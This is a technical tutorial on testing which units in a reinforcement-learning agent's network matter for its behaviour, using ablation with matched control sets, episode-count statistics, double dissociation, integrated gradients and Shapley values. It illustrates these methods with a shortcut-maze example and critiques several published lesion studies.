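Only rollouts can show whether a change in probabilities matters for behaviour, because the ablated agent's mistakes can add up or cancel out over an episode. If an ablation adds a 5 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error at each of 20 steps, the agent will make at least one such error in 64 per cent of episodes. But a wrong turn of 0.2 radians has little effect if the agent turns back at the next step.

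Once the agent has gone somewhere different, its other units receive different inputs too. A change late in the episode could then be due to the silenced unit or to the unfamiliar place where the agent ended up. Tests on stored states and tests in rollouts therefore complement each other. If silencing changes the action probabilities in stored states but not the outcome of rollouts, the agent is probably correcting its errors, or the changes occur where they don't matter. If only the rollouts change, the unit may be acting through memory, or the stored states may omit the important ones.

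### Shortcut use and total reward

Total reward is a poor measure of whether the agent uses the pink wall. An agent that ignores an open shortcut can take the long route and still earn the full reward. Shortcut use is a more sensitive measure because it should depend on the state of the wall. But it can also fall for unrelated reasons, for instance if the agent can no longer steer. The table uses invented results for three units to show how to read the two measures together.

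| | Takes an open shortcut | Reaches the goal, open | Reaches the goal, closed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 100% | 100% | |
| First unit silenced | 40% | 100% | 100% | The agent often fails to use the gap but can still navigate |
| Second unit silenced | 40% | 45% | 45% | Navigation has broken down in general |
| Third unit silenced | 96% | 100% | 50% | The agent may be treating the closed section as a gap |

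Zeroing the unit whose activation is 0.8 with the wall and 0 without it could produce the third pattern. To confirm this explanation, the investigator would count how often the agent pushes against the pink section in closed episodes.

Experiments on other agents also show that the choice of measure matters. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022), agents had to reach a target. Removing only ten units that encoded the target from the agents' GRU layer caused a large drop in a score that rewards short paths as well as success, much larger than the drop from removing 50 random units. The success rate began to fall only when more target units were removed. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), a simulated rodent had to touch orbs, sometimes with a spinning jump. Silencing some units in its core layer, which encoded features of the task, left the jump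 intact but sometimes made the rodent miss the orb, which a count of jumps would not have revealed.

### How many episodes

Suppose the rate at which the agent takes an open shortcut falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after a unit is silenced, with 50 independent episodes in each condition. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{50} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{50}} \approx 0.08.$$

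The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.05 to 0.35, so the unit could matter slightly or a great deal. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would not be distinguishable from chance. Estimating the larger fall with a standard error of 0.02 would take 750 episodes per condition.

Using the same starting positions for the intact and ablated agents makes the comparison more precise, because some starts are difficult for both. Let $b$ be the number of starts from which only the intact agent takes the shortcut, and $c$ the number from which only the ablated agent does. For $n$ pairs, the estimated fall is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

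$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the intact agent takes the shortcut from 45 of 50 starts and the ablated agent from 35 of those 45, then $b = 10$ and $c = 0$. The fall is still 0.20, but the standard error is about 0.057. Matching this with independent episodes would take about 94 per condition. Pairing helps less if the two agents fail from different starts. With $b = 14$ and $c = 4$, the standard error is 0.08 again.

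The 50 fixed starts that Liu and Borisyuk used suit this comparison. Because the maze is deterministic, an agent that always takes its most probable action will repeat the same episode from the same start, so more evidence has to come from new starts. If the agent samples its actions, the investigator can also give both versions of the agent the same random seed, although this helps less once they have moved to different places.

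### What a null result permits

A null result may only mean that the test used too few episodes. If the intact and ablated agents each take the shortcut in 45 of 50 independent episodes, the confidence interval for the difference still includes a fall of about 0.12 in the shortcut rate. Even if the outcomes match at all 50 paired starts, the ablation could change the outcome at up to about 6 per cent of all possible starts.

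If silencing a unit has no measurable effect over enough episodes, the investigator can conclude that the agent did not need that unit while the rest of the network was intact, in the states tested and for the behaviour measured. This conclusion also applies only to the replacement value used and the place where the investigator inserted it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that an ablation in a language model likewise supports a claim only about the intervention, measure and inputs used.

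Meyes and colleagues found that silencing 30 per cent of the 400 units in the first layer had no effect on an agent that only had to balance a pole, although most ablations of that size harmed the two agents that had to swing a pole up. They suggest that the silenced units either did nothing for the task or carried information that other units duplicated. An investigator has to silence units together to distinguish between these explanations.

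## Comparison groups for ablation, and what ablated agents did

Suppose silencing eight cue-sensitive units cuts the maze agent's use of an open shortcut from 96 to 60 per cent. The policy may depend on how those units respond to the pink wall, or the agent may get worse after losing any eight of its 64 recurrent units.

*From Text to Space* (2025) reports an extreme case of general damage in a language model that had to navigate a grid world. The experimenters silenced groups of units whose activity correlated with the model's position or with whether its action was correct. Silencing one of these groups made the model's output incoherent, and they ran only ten trials with it. A model with incoherent output will fail at any task, so this failure doesn't show what those units contributed to navigation.

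To separate the two explanations, the investigator silences other sets of eight units in the same way and from the same starting positions. Suppose 99 other sets are tested and two of them lower shortcut use by at least 36 percentage points. The formula used earlier for permuted labels gives

$$p = \frac{2+1}{99+1} = 0.03.$$

Running 99 control sets for 100 episodes each takes at most about 2 million steps, a third of the number used to train the agent. The p-value applies only to this agent. To make a claim about agents trained this way, the investigator subtracts the average harm from ablating the control sets from the harm from ablating the cue-sensitive set in each agent, and tests whether the difference is consistent across agents.

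### Matched control sets

Control sets chosen at random have the right number of units but may differ from the cue-sensitive set in other ways that affect the damage. The most important are how active the units are and how strongly they connect to the next layer. Let unit $i$ have mean activation $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and a vector of outgoing weights $w_i$. Replacing its activation with a constant $c_i$ changes the input to the next layer by an average squared amount of

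$$D_i = \lVert w_i \rVert^2\left[(\mu_i - c_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2\right].$$

The mean matters a great deal when the replacement is zero, but has no effect when the replacement is the mean. The table shows $D$ for five invented units.

| Unit | Mean | Standard deviation | Length of $w$ | $D$, set to zero | $D$, set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-sensitive | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
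| Well matched | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Active but steady | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Weakly connected | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Dormant | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The steady unit is a fair control for zero ablation but a poor one for mean ablation, because replacing its output with the mean barely changes it. The weights to use are those from the unit to the part of the network that receives the replacement value. If only the actor receives it, the unit's connections back into the GRU should be left out.

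A dormant unit has an activation at or near zero whatever the input. Silencing it does nothing, so including dormant units in the control set exaggerates the difference between ablating control units and ablating cue-sensitive ones. If 20 of the 56 candidate control units were dormant, a random set of eight would contain nearly three of them on average. One way to exclude them is to divide each unit's average absolute activation by the average for the whole layer and remove units with a ratio close to zero. It is best to measure dormancy in the test episodes, since a unit that is active elsewhere may be silent there.

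Matching units one at a time can still leave the sets unequal. Cue-sensitive units rise and fall together, so their effects on the next layer can add up. In the extreme case of eight units with identical activations and identical outgoing weights, silencing them together produces a squared change 64 times that of one unit. Eight units that vary independently produce a change only eight times as large under mean ablation. It is therefore worth calculating the change for the whole set,

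$$D_S = \operatorname{mean}_t \Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(a_{it} - c_i) \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $a_{it}$ is unit $i$'s activation at step $t$, and keeping only control sets with a similar value.

Training may have given cue-sensitive units large outgoing weights because the policy needs them, and a comparison with equally well-connected units ignores that advantage. It is therefore sensible to report results for both random and matched control sets. Random sets show whether cue-sensitive units matter more than typical units, while matched sets show whether they matter more than other units that send equally strong signals.

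By the end of training, a large share of the layer may pass the cut-off that Liu and Borisyuk used for the landmark score, leaving too few units for a control set of equal size. If 40 of 64 units pass, for example, only 24 remain. The investigator can instead silence small sets drawn from the whole layer, and test whether silencing sets with higher average landmark scores does more harm than silencing others with the same $D_S$.

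### A comparison with other spatial units

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) used control sets to address a more specific objection in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. The agent had one recurrent network that tracked its location and another, the policy network, that chose its actions. Some of the 256 units in a layer of the first network developed regular firing patterns like those of grid cells. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the program stored this layer's activations and fed the stored copy to the policy network as a record of the goal's location. The experimenters silenced a quarter of the units in this stored copy, leaving the agent's signal of its current location intact.

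The agent had 90 seconds to find an unmarked goal in a square arena as many times as possible. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from a new random place.

| Units silenced | Average score over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| The 25% most grid-like | 126.1 |
| A random 25%, sparing strongly directional units | 152.5 |
| 64 units with several firing fields but no grid pattern | 151.7 |

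The last group is the most informative control. Grid-like units are active in several separate places, called fields, and any unit with several fields might help the agent identify the goal's location. The experimenters therefore chose other units with 3 to 13 fields, the same range as the grid-like units. Silencing them did no more harm than silencing random units, so having several fields does not explain why silencing grid-like units did more harm.

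The difference itself is modest, at about 2.6 arrivals per episode. Banino and colleagues give it as 0.38 standard deviations for both comparisons. If scores are roughly normal, an episode with random units silenced would beat one with grid-like units silenced about 61 per cent of the time. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42 also looks too narrow. For 100 episodes per condition, the formula in their supplement gives a standard error of

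$$\sqrt{\frac{200}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.38^2}{400}} \approx 0.14,$$

and so an interval from about 0.10 to 0.66. Leaving out the first term reproduces the published interval. The corrected interval still excludes zero, but it covers anything from a slight effect to a substantial one.

The agent in this experiment had also trained with damage. Every 100 training steps, the program silenced a new random 20 per cent of the stored goal code so that the policy network would learn to cope with missing units. Banino and colleagues think this explains why the lesions had fairly mild effects. Training this way had the advantage of making a partly silenced code familiar to the network, but it probably also encouraged the network to spread information across many units. Their standard agent, trained without this damage, averaged 289 in the same arena. Part of the gap between 289 and the scores in the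 table could come from the difference in training, so the gap does not measure how much the lesions lowered the score.

Both controls had the same number of units as the grid-like set, and one also matched its number of fields, but the described procedure does not match activity or outgoing weight. Both controls excluded strongly directional units, but the rule for choosing the grid-like set did not. If some grid-like units also signalled direction, losing that signal could account for part of the difference. All the episodes came from a single agent, chosen for its high performance.

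### Silencing larger and larger groups

Silencing groups of only one size can miss redundancy, such as the two copies of unit A in the corridor of doors. The investigator can instead silence the top one, two, four, eight and sixteen cue-sensitive units, ranked on separate episodes, and plot the harm alongside the harm from silencing matched sets of the same sizes.

If performance drops after the first few units are silenced and then levels off, the agent probably relies mostly on a small group of units. If performance holds until many units have been silenced, the units may duplicate one another. If the cue-sensitive and control curves coincide, the cue-sensitive units are no more important than the others. The size of each drop depends on the order of silencing, because the harm from losing a unit depends on which others are already silent. Shapley values, covered in the next section, average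 over the possible orders. The comparison also becomes less useful as the groups grow. With 30 cue-sensitive units in a layer of 64, every control set of 30 must come from the remaining 34 units, so the control sets are nearly identical.

Meyes and colleagues silenced groups of units in their pole-balancing agents without choosing the units by their response to a cue, so their results are most useful here for showing what arbitrary damage does. They trained a separate agent for each of three tasks, with 400 units in the first hidden layer of the actor and 300 in the second. They silenced a block of neighbouring units, from 5 to 90 per cent of a layer, then moved the block along by ten units and tested again. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so each block is much like a random set, although neighbouring blocks overlap.

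| Task | Blocks in the first layer | Blocks in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | Performance fell slowly as blocks grew | Performance fell sharply even with small blocks |
| Swing up a pendulum | Performance fell slowly as blocks grew | Little effect up to a third of the layer |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Generally no effect up to half the layer | Performance fell sharply even with small blocks |

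These are averages, and blocks of the same size had very different effects. In the cart-pole swing-up task, silencing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail, while almost all other blocks of that size left its return close to normal. Suppose silencing 20 cue-sensitive units had also made this agent fail. A single control block would probably have been harmless, but at least two of the 29 blocks that Meyes and colleagues plotted did comparable damage, so the p-value would be no lower than 3/30, or 0.10.

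Silencing some blocks increased the agent's return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that certain units play competing roles, and that removing one side helps. With so many blocks, some of the improvements could also be due to chance, and repeating the best ones on new episodes would help to check this. Either way, silencing a control set can raise or lower the return, and a test should allow for both.

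They interpret the results for the two layers as evidence that the first layer represents how to swing a pole up and the second how to control a cart. This fits the results, since damage to the first layer hurt both agents that had to swing something up, and damage to the second hurt both agents that had a cart. However, each task had its own network, so one agent might tolerate damage to a layer because its task needs fewer units there, whatever that layer represents. Testing whether the two abilities are separate would require a single agent that does both.

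Meyes and colleagues also found that two harmful ablations changed how the remaining first-layer units correlated with the agent's actions. In a layer without recurrent connections, silencing some units cannot directly change how the others respond to a given input, so the correlations probably changed because the failing agent encountered different situations and took different actions. Ablating a control set of units would probably change them too if it made the agent fail.

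### The pattern expected of a cue unit

If an agent uses a unit to respond to the pink wall, silencing that unit should do the most harm when the state of the wall affects the best action, and little harm at other times. The table applies this prediction to an agent that normally takes the shortcut when it is open.

| Stage of the episode | If the agent uses the unit only for the wall | If silencing causes general damage |
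|---|---|---|
| Before the wall section first comes into view | Little or no effect | Harm |
| After the first view, before the agent commits to a route | Large effect | Harm |
| Once the agent is in the corridor and heading for the goal | Little or no effect | Harm |

The investigator can test each row separately by silencing the unit only during that row's stage, using a replacement value that does not signal an open passage.

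A large effect at the point of choice is not enough on its own, since that may be where the policy is easiest to disturb. If an agent is almost equally likely to turn left or right, a small change in the logits can reverse its preference, whatever caused the change. The matched sets correct for this. Let $H$ be the average change in the action probabilities, measured by their divergence from the intact policy. The selective effect of the cue-sensitive set is

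$$\left(H^{\text{cue}}_{\text{choice}} - H^{\text{cue}}_{\text{elsewhere}}\right) - \left(H^{\text{matched}}_{\text{choice}} - H^{\text{matched}}_{\text{elsewhere}}\right).$$

If ablating the cue-sensitive set produces divergences of 0.30 nats at the choice and 0.03 elsewhere, and ablating the matched sets produces averages of 0.08 and 0.05, the selective effect is (0.30 − 0.03) − (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.24 nats.

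Even if silencing a unit also harms behaviour elsewhere, the agent may still use that unit for the cue, because the unit may also carry information about position. Another check is to silence cue-sensitive units in an agent that has learned to ignore the shortcut. This should have little effect on the agent's route, even if the units' scores are high.

### Double dissociation

A single selective deficit could arise because one task is more fragile than the other. Suppose silencing the cue-sensitive units lowers shortcut use by 36 points but success in closed episodes by only 3. Using the shortcut might require more precise steering, so any equally severe damage could have the same result.

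A double dissociation makes this explanation much less likely. It requires two groups of units and two tasks, with each group mattering more than the other for a different task. In the invented results below, the second group consists of units tuned to the agent's heading.

| Units silenced | Fall in shortcut use | Fall in success when the passage is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-sensitive | 36 points | 3 points |
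| Heading-tuned | 10 points | 40 points |

Each ablation does more harm than the other on one of the two measures, so the two groups of units must contribute differently to the agent's behaviour. If the ablations differed only in severity, the more severe one should do more harm on both measures.

However, the two groups need not be separate modules. Both can contribute to both tasks, and each may have other functions that neither task measures. The result also does not identify what information the agent lost. The cue-sensitive units might also signal the agent's position near the gap, and losing that signal alone could reduce shortcut use. Scores on both measures must also be high enough before ablation for a drop to be detectable.

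### Direction and state units in a grid world

Lan and colleagues found a double dissociation in 20 recurrent agents trained from different random seeds. Each agent moved through an 8 by 8 grid of uniquely numbered squares. The numbers changed places on every trial, so the agent could not memorise a map. It had a rough estimate of the goal's coordinates, and also of a landmark's coordinates when it was on or next to the landmark's square.

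At each step the agent could move to an adjacent square by choosing either a direction, such as up, or the square's number. The experimenters call these direction actions and state actions. A direction action suits an agent that can detect roughly which way the goal lies, while a state action suits one that can identify the specific square to move to. Some trials allowed both kinds of action, and others only one.

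The recurrent layer had 100 LSTM units. Most were mixed, responding to place and landmarks together, and only 6.4 per cent responded to landmarks alone. The experimenters chose which units to silence by measuring how much of the variance in each action logit a unit's internal cell state could explain, rather than by using these categories. They averaged the results separately over the four direction logits and the four state logits. The units that best explained the direction logits became the "vector" group, and those that best explained the state logits became the "transition" group. A control group, called "unspecialised", contained the units that explained least of either.

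The paper gives the size of these groups as 10 units in the main text and the description of the lesions, but as 20 in a figure caption and the description of a decoding analysis. A chi-squared test comparing the groups' tuning included 600 units, which fits three groups of 10 in each of 20 agents, whereas groups of 20 would have given 1,200.

The experimenters ablated each group of units by setting their cell states and outputs to zero. They ran each ablated agent for 4,000 trials and counted how many more steps it needed than the intact agent. The effect of ablation depended strongly on which actions were available ($F(4,76) = 34.09$, $p < 0.0001$).

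| Actions available | Lesion that did more harm | Compared with | $t(19)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | Vector | Transition | 5.12 |
| Directions only | Vector | Unspecialised | 10.31 |
| States only | Transition | Vector | 9.27 |
| States only | Transition | Unspecialised | 7.27 |
| Both | Vector | Unspecialised | 12.76 |
| Both | Transition | Unspecialised | 5.23 |

The table omits the signs of the $t$ values, which depend only on the order of subtraction. All the reported p-values are 0.002 or lower. The tests have 19 degrees of freedom, so each of the 20 agents counted as one observation. The dissociation is therefore consistent across training runs.

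The lesions also changed which kind of action the agents preferred when both were available. Intact agents chose directions on 73.2 per cent of steps. Silencing the vector group lowered this share ($t(19) = -7.61$), and silencing the transition group raised it ($t(19) = 6.44$).

These results are good evidence that the two groups affect different actions, but the selection method makes this less surprising. A unit that explains the direction logits well is a likely candidate for driving them. The program also blocks the state actions when only directions are available, by giving them large negative logits, so units that influence the policy only through the state logits can't affect the agent's choices in that condition. The lesions still provide evidence that the correlations don't, because a unit can correlate with a logit without influencing it.

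The unspecialised units are a weak control for the same reason. The experimenters chose them for having the least relation to the agent's outputs, so ablating them was likely to do little harm, and the published method does not match them for activity or outgoing weight. Their joint activity still separated landmarks from other squares and reflected location within each. The direct comparison between the vector and transition groups is more convincing because both were strongly related to the outputs.

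### What these lesions leave open about landmark units

The transition group contained more landmark information than the vector group. Its units were more likely than expected to be landmark or mixed units, and a decoder trained on their activity was better at telling whether the agent was next to a landmark ($|t(38)| = 14.16$). However, the lesions do not show whether landmark units as a class are necessary for choosing states, because the experimenters selected the group by its relation to the outputs and silenced landmark, mixed and any spatial units in it together. The damage could have come mainly from the mixed units, which were about ten times as common as landmark units in the layer as a whole.

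A direct test would silence each agent's landmark units, about six on average. The controls would be units without landmark tuning that explain the state logits equally well and have similar activity and outgoing weights. Intact agents were more likely to use a state action when moving to a landmark. If this preference depends on landmark units, silencing them should weaken it and have little effect on moves between ordinary squares.

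### Other lesions of units chosen by their tuning

Some researchers studying other kinds of network did choose units by what they responded to. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* describes silencing the 22 units in a vision model that contributed most to decoding where the model was looking, with 22 random units as the control. The selected units were the top 0.05 per cent, which implies a pool of about 44,000. A pool that large should make it possible to match the controls for activity and outgoing weight as well as number.

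*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* used networks trained on five decision tasks. The experimenters silenced units whose activity fell as the value of an offer or a choice rose, and measured the change from the intact network. That comparison shows how much harm the lesion did, but not whether silencing other units would have done as much. In a separate experiment, they sorted the units into functional pools and silenced each pool in turn. Each pool can then serve as a comparison for the others, if the analysis accounts for differences in pool size.

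Lesioning a network that contains cue-selective units does not necessarily test whether those units matter for behaviour. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks* identified units that were more active after one task cue than after another. Its lesions removed classes of connections, such as those from inhibitory units to other inhibitory units. These lesions can show whether the network needs a type of connection to hold the cue in memory, but each class may include connections to and from units that are not selective for the cue.

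*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a maze experiment that is closer to the shortcut task. The experimenters looked for patterns of joint activity that correlated with the agent's movements through space, and typically took the top five to ten. When they set these patterns to zero or replaced them with noise, the agent's performance collapsed. They concluded that the patterns drive navigation. General damage would also produce a collapse, so the conclusion depends on how much disrupting other patterns with equally large activity harms performance. Each pattern combines many units, so the result does not show that any single unit matters by itself.

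## Measuring contributions when units share or duplicate work

Silencing a group of units shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on the whole group. Dividing that effect among the units requires a rule that assigns each unit a contribution, meaning its share of an output or of the agent's performance. Different rules can give the same unit very different contributions, especially when units duplicate one another.

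### Weight times activation

The simplest rule applies to units in the last hidden layer of the actor's branch, which feed directly into the action logits. The logit for action $k$ is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ki}$ is its weight to that logit and $b_k$ is a constant. The unit's contribution to the logit is $w_{ki}a_i$. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the logit.

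Suppose an agent can only go forward or turn left, both constants are zero, and three units feed the logits.

| Unit | Activation | Weights (forward, left) | Contributions (forward, left) | Difference | Goes forward if the unit is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 3.0, 3.0 | 2.4, 2.4 | 0 | 65% |
| F | 0.5 | 1.0, −1.0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
| G | 0.4 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.4 | 73% |

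The logits are 2.7 and 2.1, so the intact agent goes forward with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 65 per cent. Unit E makes by far the largest contribution to both logits, but silencing it doesn't change this probability, because E raises both logits equally and the softmax function depends only on the difference between them.

The maze agent has four actions, so it has several differences between logits. One solution is to subtract the unit's average contribution across the four logits from its contribution to each. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) made the same correction in a network that classifies handwritten digits.

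The size of a unit's weights is a less reliable guide to its contribution. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared the average size of each hidden unit's weights with its contribution to accuracy in small digit classifiers. When training did not penalise large weights, the correlation was close to zero in networks with about 50 hidden units, which was just enough for the task. The correlation was higher in larger networks and in those trained with a penalty.

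Weight times activation also measures every contribution against an activation of zero, which may not be the relevant comparison. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.6 without the pink wall and 0.8 with it, and its weight to the forward logit is 2.0 lower than its weight to the left logit. With the wall present, the unit contributes −1.6 to the preference for forward over left. Only −0.4 of that is due to the wall, because the unit would have contributed −1.2 without it. Multiplying the weight by the change in activation measures the response to the cue, provided the agent is at the same place and heading in both conditions.

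### Gradients and baselines

Units in the GRU layer affect the logits only through the actor's branch, so no single weight describes their influence. The usual substitute is the gradient, the rate at which an output $F$ changes as the unit's activation changes slightly. Here $F$ could be the forward logit minus the left logit. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

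The gradient-based estimate would equal the exact effect of setting the unit to zero if the rest of the network were linear. In a real network, the gradient may change as the unit's activation falls, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose a unit has activation $y$ and the output is $\min(y, 1)$. At $y = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation estimates the unit's contribution as zero, although silencing the unit would reduce the output from 1 to 0. If the output is instead $\max(y-1, 0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, but the output is only 0.1. These are corrected versions of two examples in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), which has max instead of min in the first, and in the second puts $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is zero.

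Integrated gradients avoid both errors by adding up the gradient's effect along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method to credit a network's inputs, and Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden units under the name conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues then showed that conductance could be written in a form that is easier to compute:

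$$C_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The method moves the network's input in a straight line from a chosen baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to its actual value ($\alpha = 1$). At each small step, it multiplies the gradient by the change in the unit's activation, then adds up the results. If $y$ starts from zero, the method gives 1 in the first example and 0.1 in the second, which are the true changes in output.

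Under integrated gradients, the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, even if the units duplicate one another. Suppose units A and B rise together from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline to the actual input, and the output is $\min(A+B, 1)$. At the end of the path, the gradient is zero for both units, so gradient times activation is zero too. Silencing either unit alone also has no effect. But the output rises with both units during the first half of the path, so each has an integrated-gradients contribution of 0.5.

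Ablation is therefore an imperfect standard for judging these methods. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 images and, for each, silenced the ten highest-ranked channels of an image classifier one at a time. The drop in the predicted label's logit correlated at 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation alone. They point out that silencing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient, so this test favours gradient times activation. In the example with A and B, both single-unit ablation and gradient times activation would indicate that neither unit matters.

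Shrikumar and colleagues instead reset many units at once to their baseline activations and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' contributions. In their digit classifier, integrated gradients with ten steps took about 40 times as long as multiplying the gradient by the unit's difference from its baseline, and were no more accurate. The researchers still advise against relying on the simpler method in general, because it fails when a later unit has saturated, as in the example with $\min(y,1)$. Integrated gradients are also not guaranteed to be right when only part of a layer is reset, since their sum must match the change in output only when every unit returns to its baseline.

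The choice of baseline matters too. *Axiomatic Attribution* derived integrated gradients from formal requirements and claimed that the method was unique. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to this claim. Their paper gives four other sets of requirements, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods that take a baseline as given. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, but calls the choice of baseline an open question.

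A better baseline for the maze agent than an observation of 36 zeros is the observation it would have received from the same position with the shortcut open. The zeros, equivalent to the black image usually used as a baseline for image classifiers, would put a wall at zero distance in every direction. With the shortcut open in the baseline, the contributions of the 64 GRU units to the difference between two logits would add up to the wall's effect on that difference. The baseline must also include the memory from a replay with the shortcut open, because the GRU may already hold information about the wall. If the investigator changed only the current observation, a unit that stored information about a wall now out of view would be assigned no contribution.

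*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) used hidden-unit attribution to rank neurons in a text-retrieval model. *Understanding RL Vision* applied attribution to a reinforcement-learning agent that plays the video game CoinRun. It traced the agent's value estimate back to features in a hidden layer to see which objects predicted success or failure. An investigator studying the maze agent's actions would trace the actor's logits instead of the value estimate.

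### Contributions to a representation

A unit can also contribute to a pattern of activity rather than to an output. Liu and Borisyuk measured this kind of contribution by comparing landmark-sensitive units with other units in the shortcut maze.

Liu and Borisyuk noticed that a trained agent's activity often fell into separate clusters depending on which route it was taking. To measure this, they collected all the steps at which the agent was still below the corridor and divided them by the route it went on to take. Each step is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They paired points from the two sets, using each point at most once, in the way that minimised the total distance:

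$$W = \frac{1}{N D}\,\min \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert .$$

$u_i$ is a point from before the shortcut, $v_j$ is a point from before the long route, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two points in the data. The score is a form of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. Suppose one unit had activations of 0.1 and 0.4 before the shortcut and 0.5 and 0.9 before the long route. Either pairing gives a total distance of 0.9, so with $N = 2$ and $D = 1$, the score is 0.45.

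Liu and Borisyuk calculated this score late in training, once for the landmark-sensitive units alone and once for the rest, and found that the landmark-sensitive units separated the two routes better. The difference can't be a direct response to the pink wall, because the open-shortcut episodes they used had no pink wall. They show the result in box plots and do not give the size of the difference as a number.

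The agents chose their own routes in this comparison, so units tuned to position or heading could separate the routes without representing the agent's plan. Replaying prescribed trajectories would not solve this, because position and heading would still differ between the routes. Distances also tend to grow with the number of units, so the two groups are comparable only if $D$ comes from the same group of units as the distances.

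The score measures how much a unit contributes to a representation, not to the agent's actions. Units A and B in the corridor of doors would get the same score, although the policy uses only A. Liu and Borisyuk left ablation to future work, so it remains unknown whether landmark-sensitive units affect the agent's route.

### Two units that each suffice

Ablation would measure an effect on action, but silencing units one at a time can miss units that duplicate each other's work. Suppose two units respond to the state of the wall, and the agent takes an open shortcut in 90 per cent of episodes if at least one of them is intact, but in only 30 per cent if the investigator silences both. Silencing either alone has no effect, which might suggest that neither matters.

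The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a payment among cooperating players, solves this by averaging each unit's contribution over every order in which the units can be restored. The investigator silences both units and restores them one at a time. Whichever unit is restored first raises shortcut use from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6, and the second adds nothing. Each unit comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is $(0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3$.

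For a set $N$ of $n$ units, let $v(S)$ be the agent's performance when the units in $S$ are intact and the rest of $N$ are silent. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets is the gain from restoring unit $i$ when the units in $S$ are already intact. The fraction in front is the proportion of restoration orders in which exactly those units come before unit $i$.

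It is the only rule with all of the following properties:

- The values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference in performance between having all the units intact and having none.
- Two units that are interchangeable in every combination have equal values.
- A unit that never changes performance has a value of zero.
- If the performance measure is the sum of two others, so is each unit's value.

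The value gives duplicated units credit, but it does not show that they are duplicates. The table compares the example with two others that match its performance when both units are intact and when both are silent.

| How the two units work | Shortcut use with neither, one or both intact | Fall from silencing one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
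| Each adds its own effect | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The Shapley value is 0.3 in every row, and the joint effect is 0.6. The falls from single ablations add up to 0 in the first row, 0.6 in the second and 1.2 in the third, so they match the joint effect only in the second. The interaction in the last column distinguishes all three cases. It is the gain from restoring both units together, minus the sum of the gains from restoring each one while the other stays silenced. In a larger network, the investigator averages these gains over the possible states of the other units. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one means the units achieve more together than they do separately.

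Integrated gradients would also give each unit an equal share, as in the example of $\min(A+B,1)$. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes integrated gradients as the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. The two methods can still give different results, because integrated gradients change all the units gradually and together, while the Shapley value restores them fully, one at a time.

### Sampling orders

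An exact calculation requires measuring the agent's performance with every combination of intact and silent units. For eight cue-sensitive units there are $2^8 = 256$ combinations. Testing each in 100 open episodes of the shortcut maze takes at most 5.1 million steps, fewer than the agent's training took. For all 64 GRU units there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations, so the investigator has to sample them.

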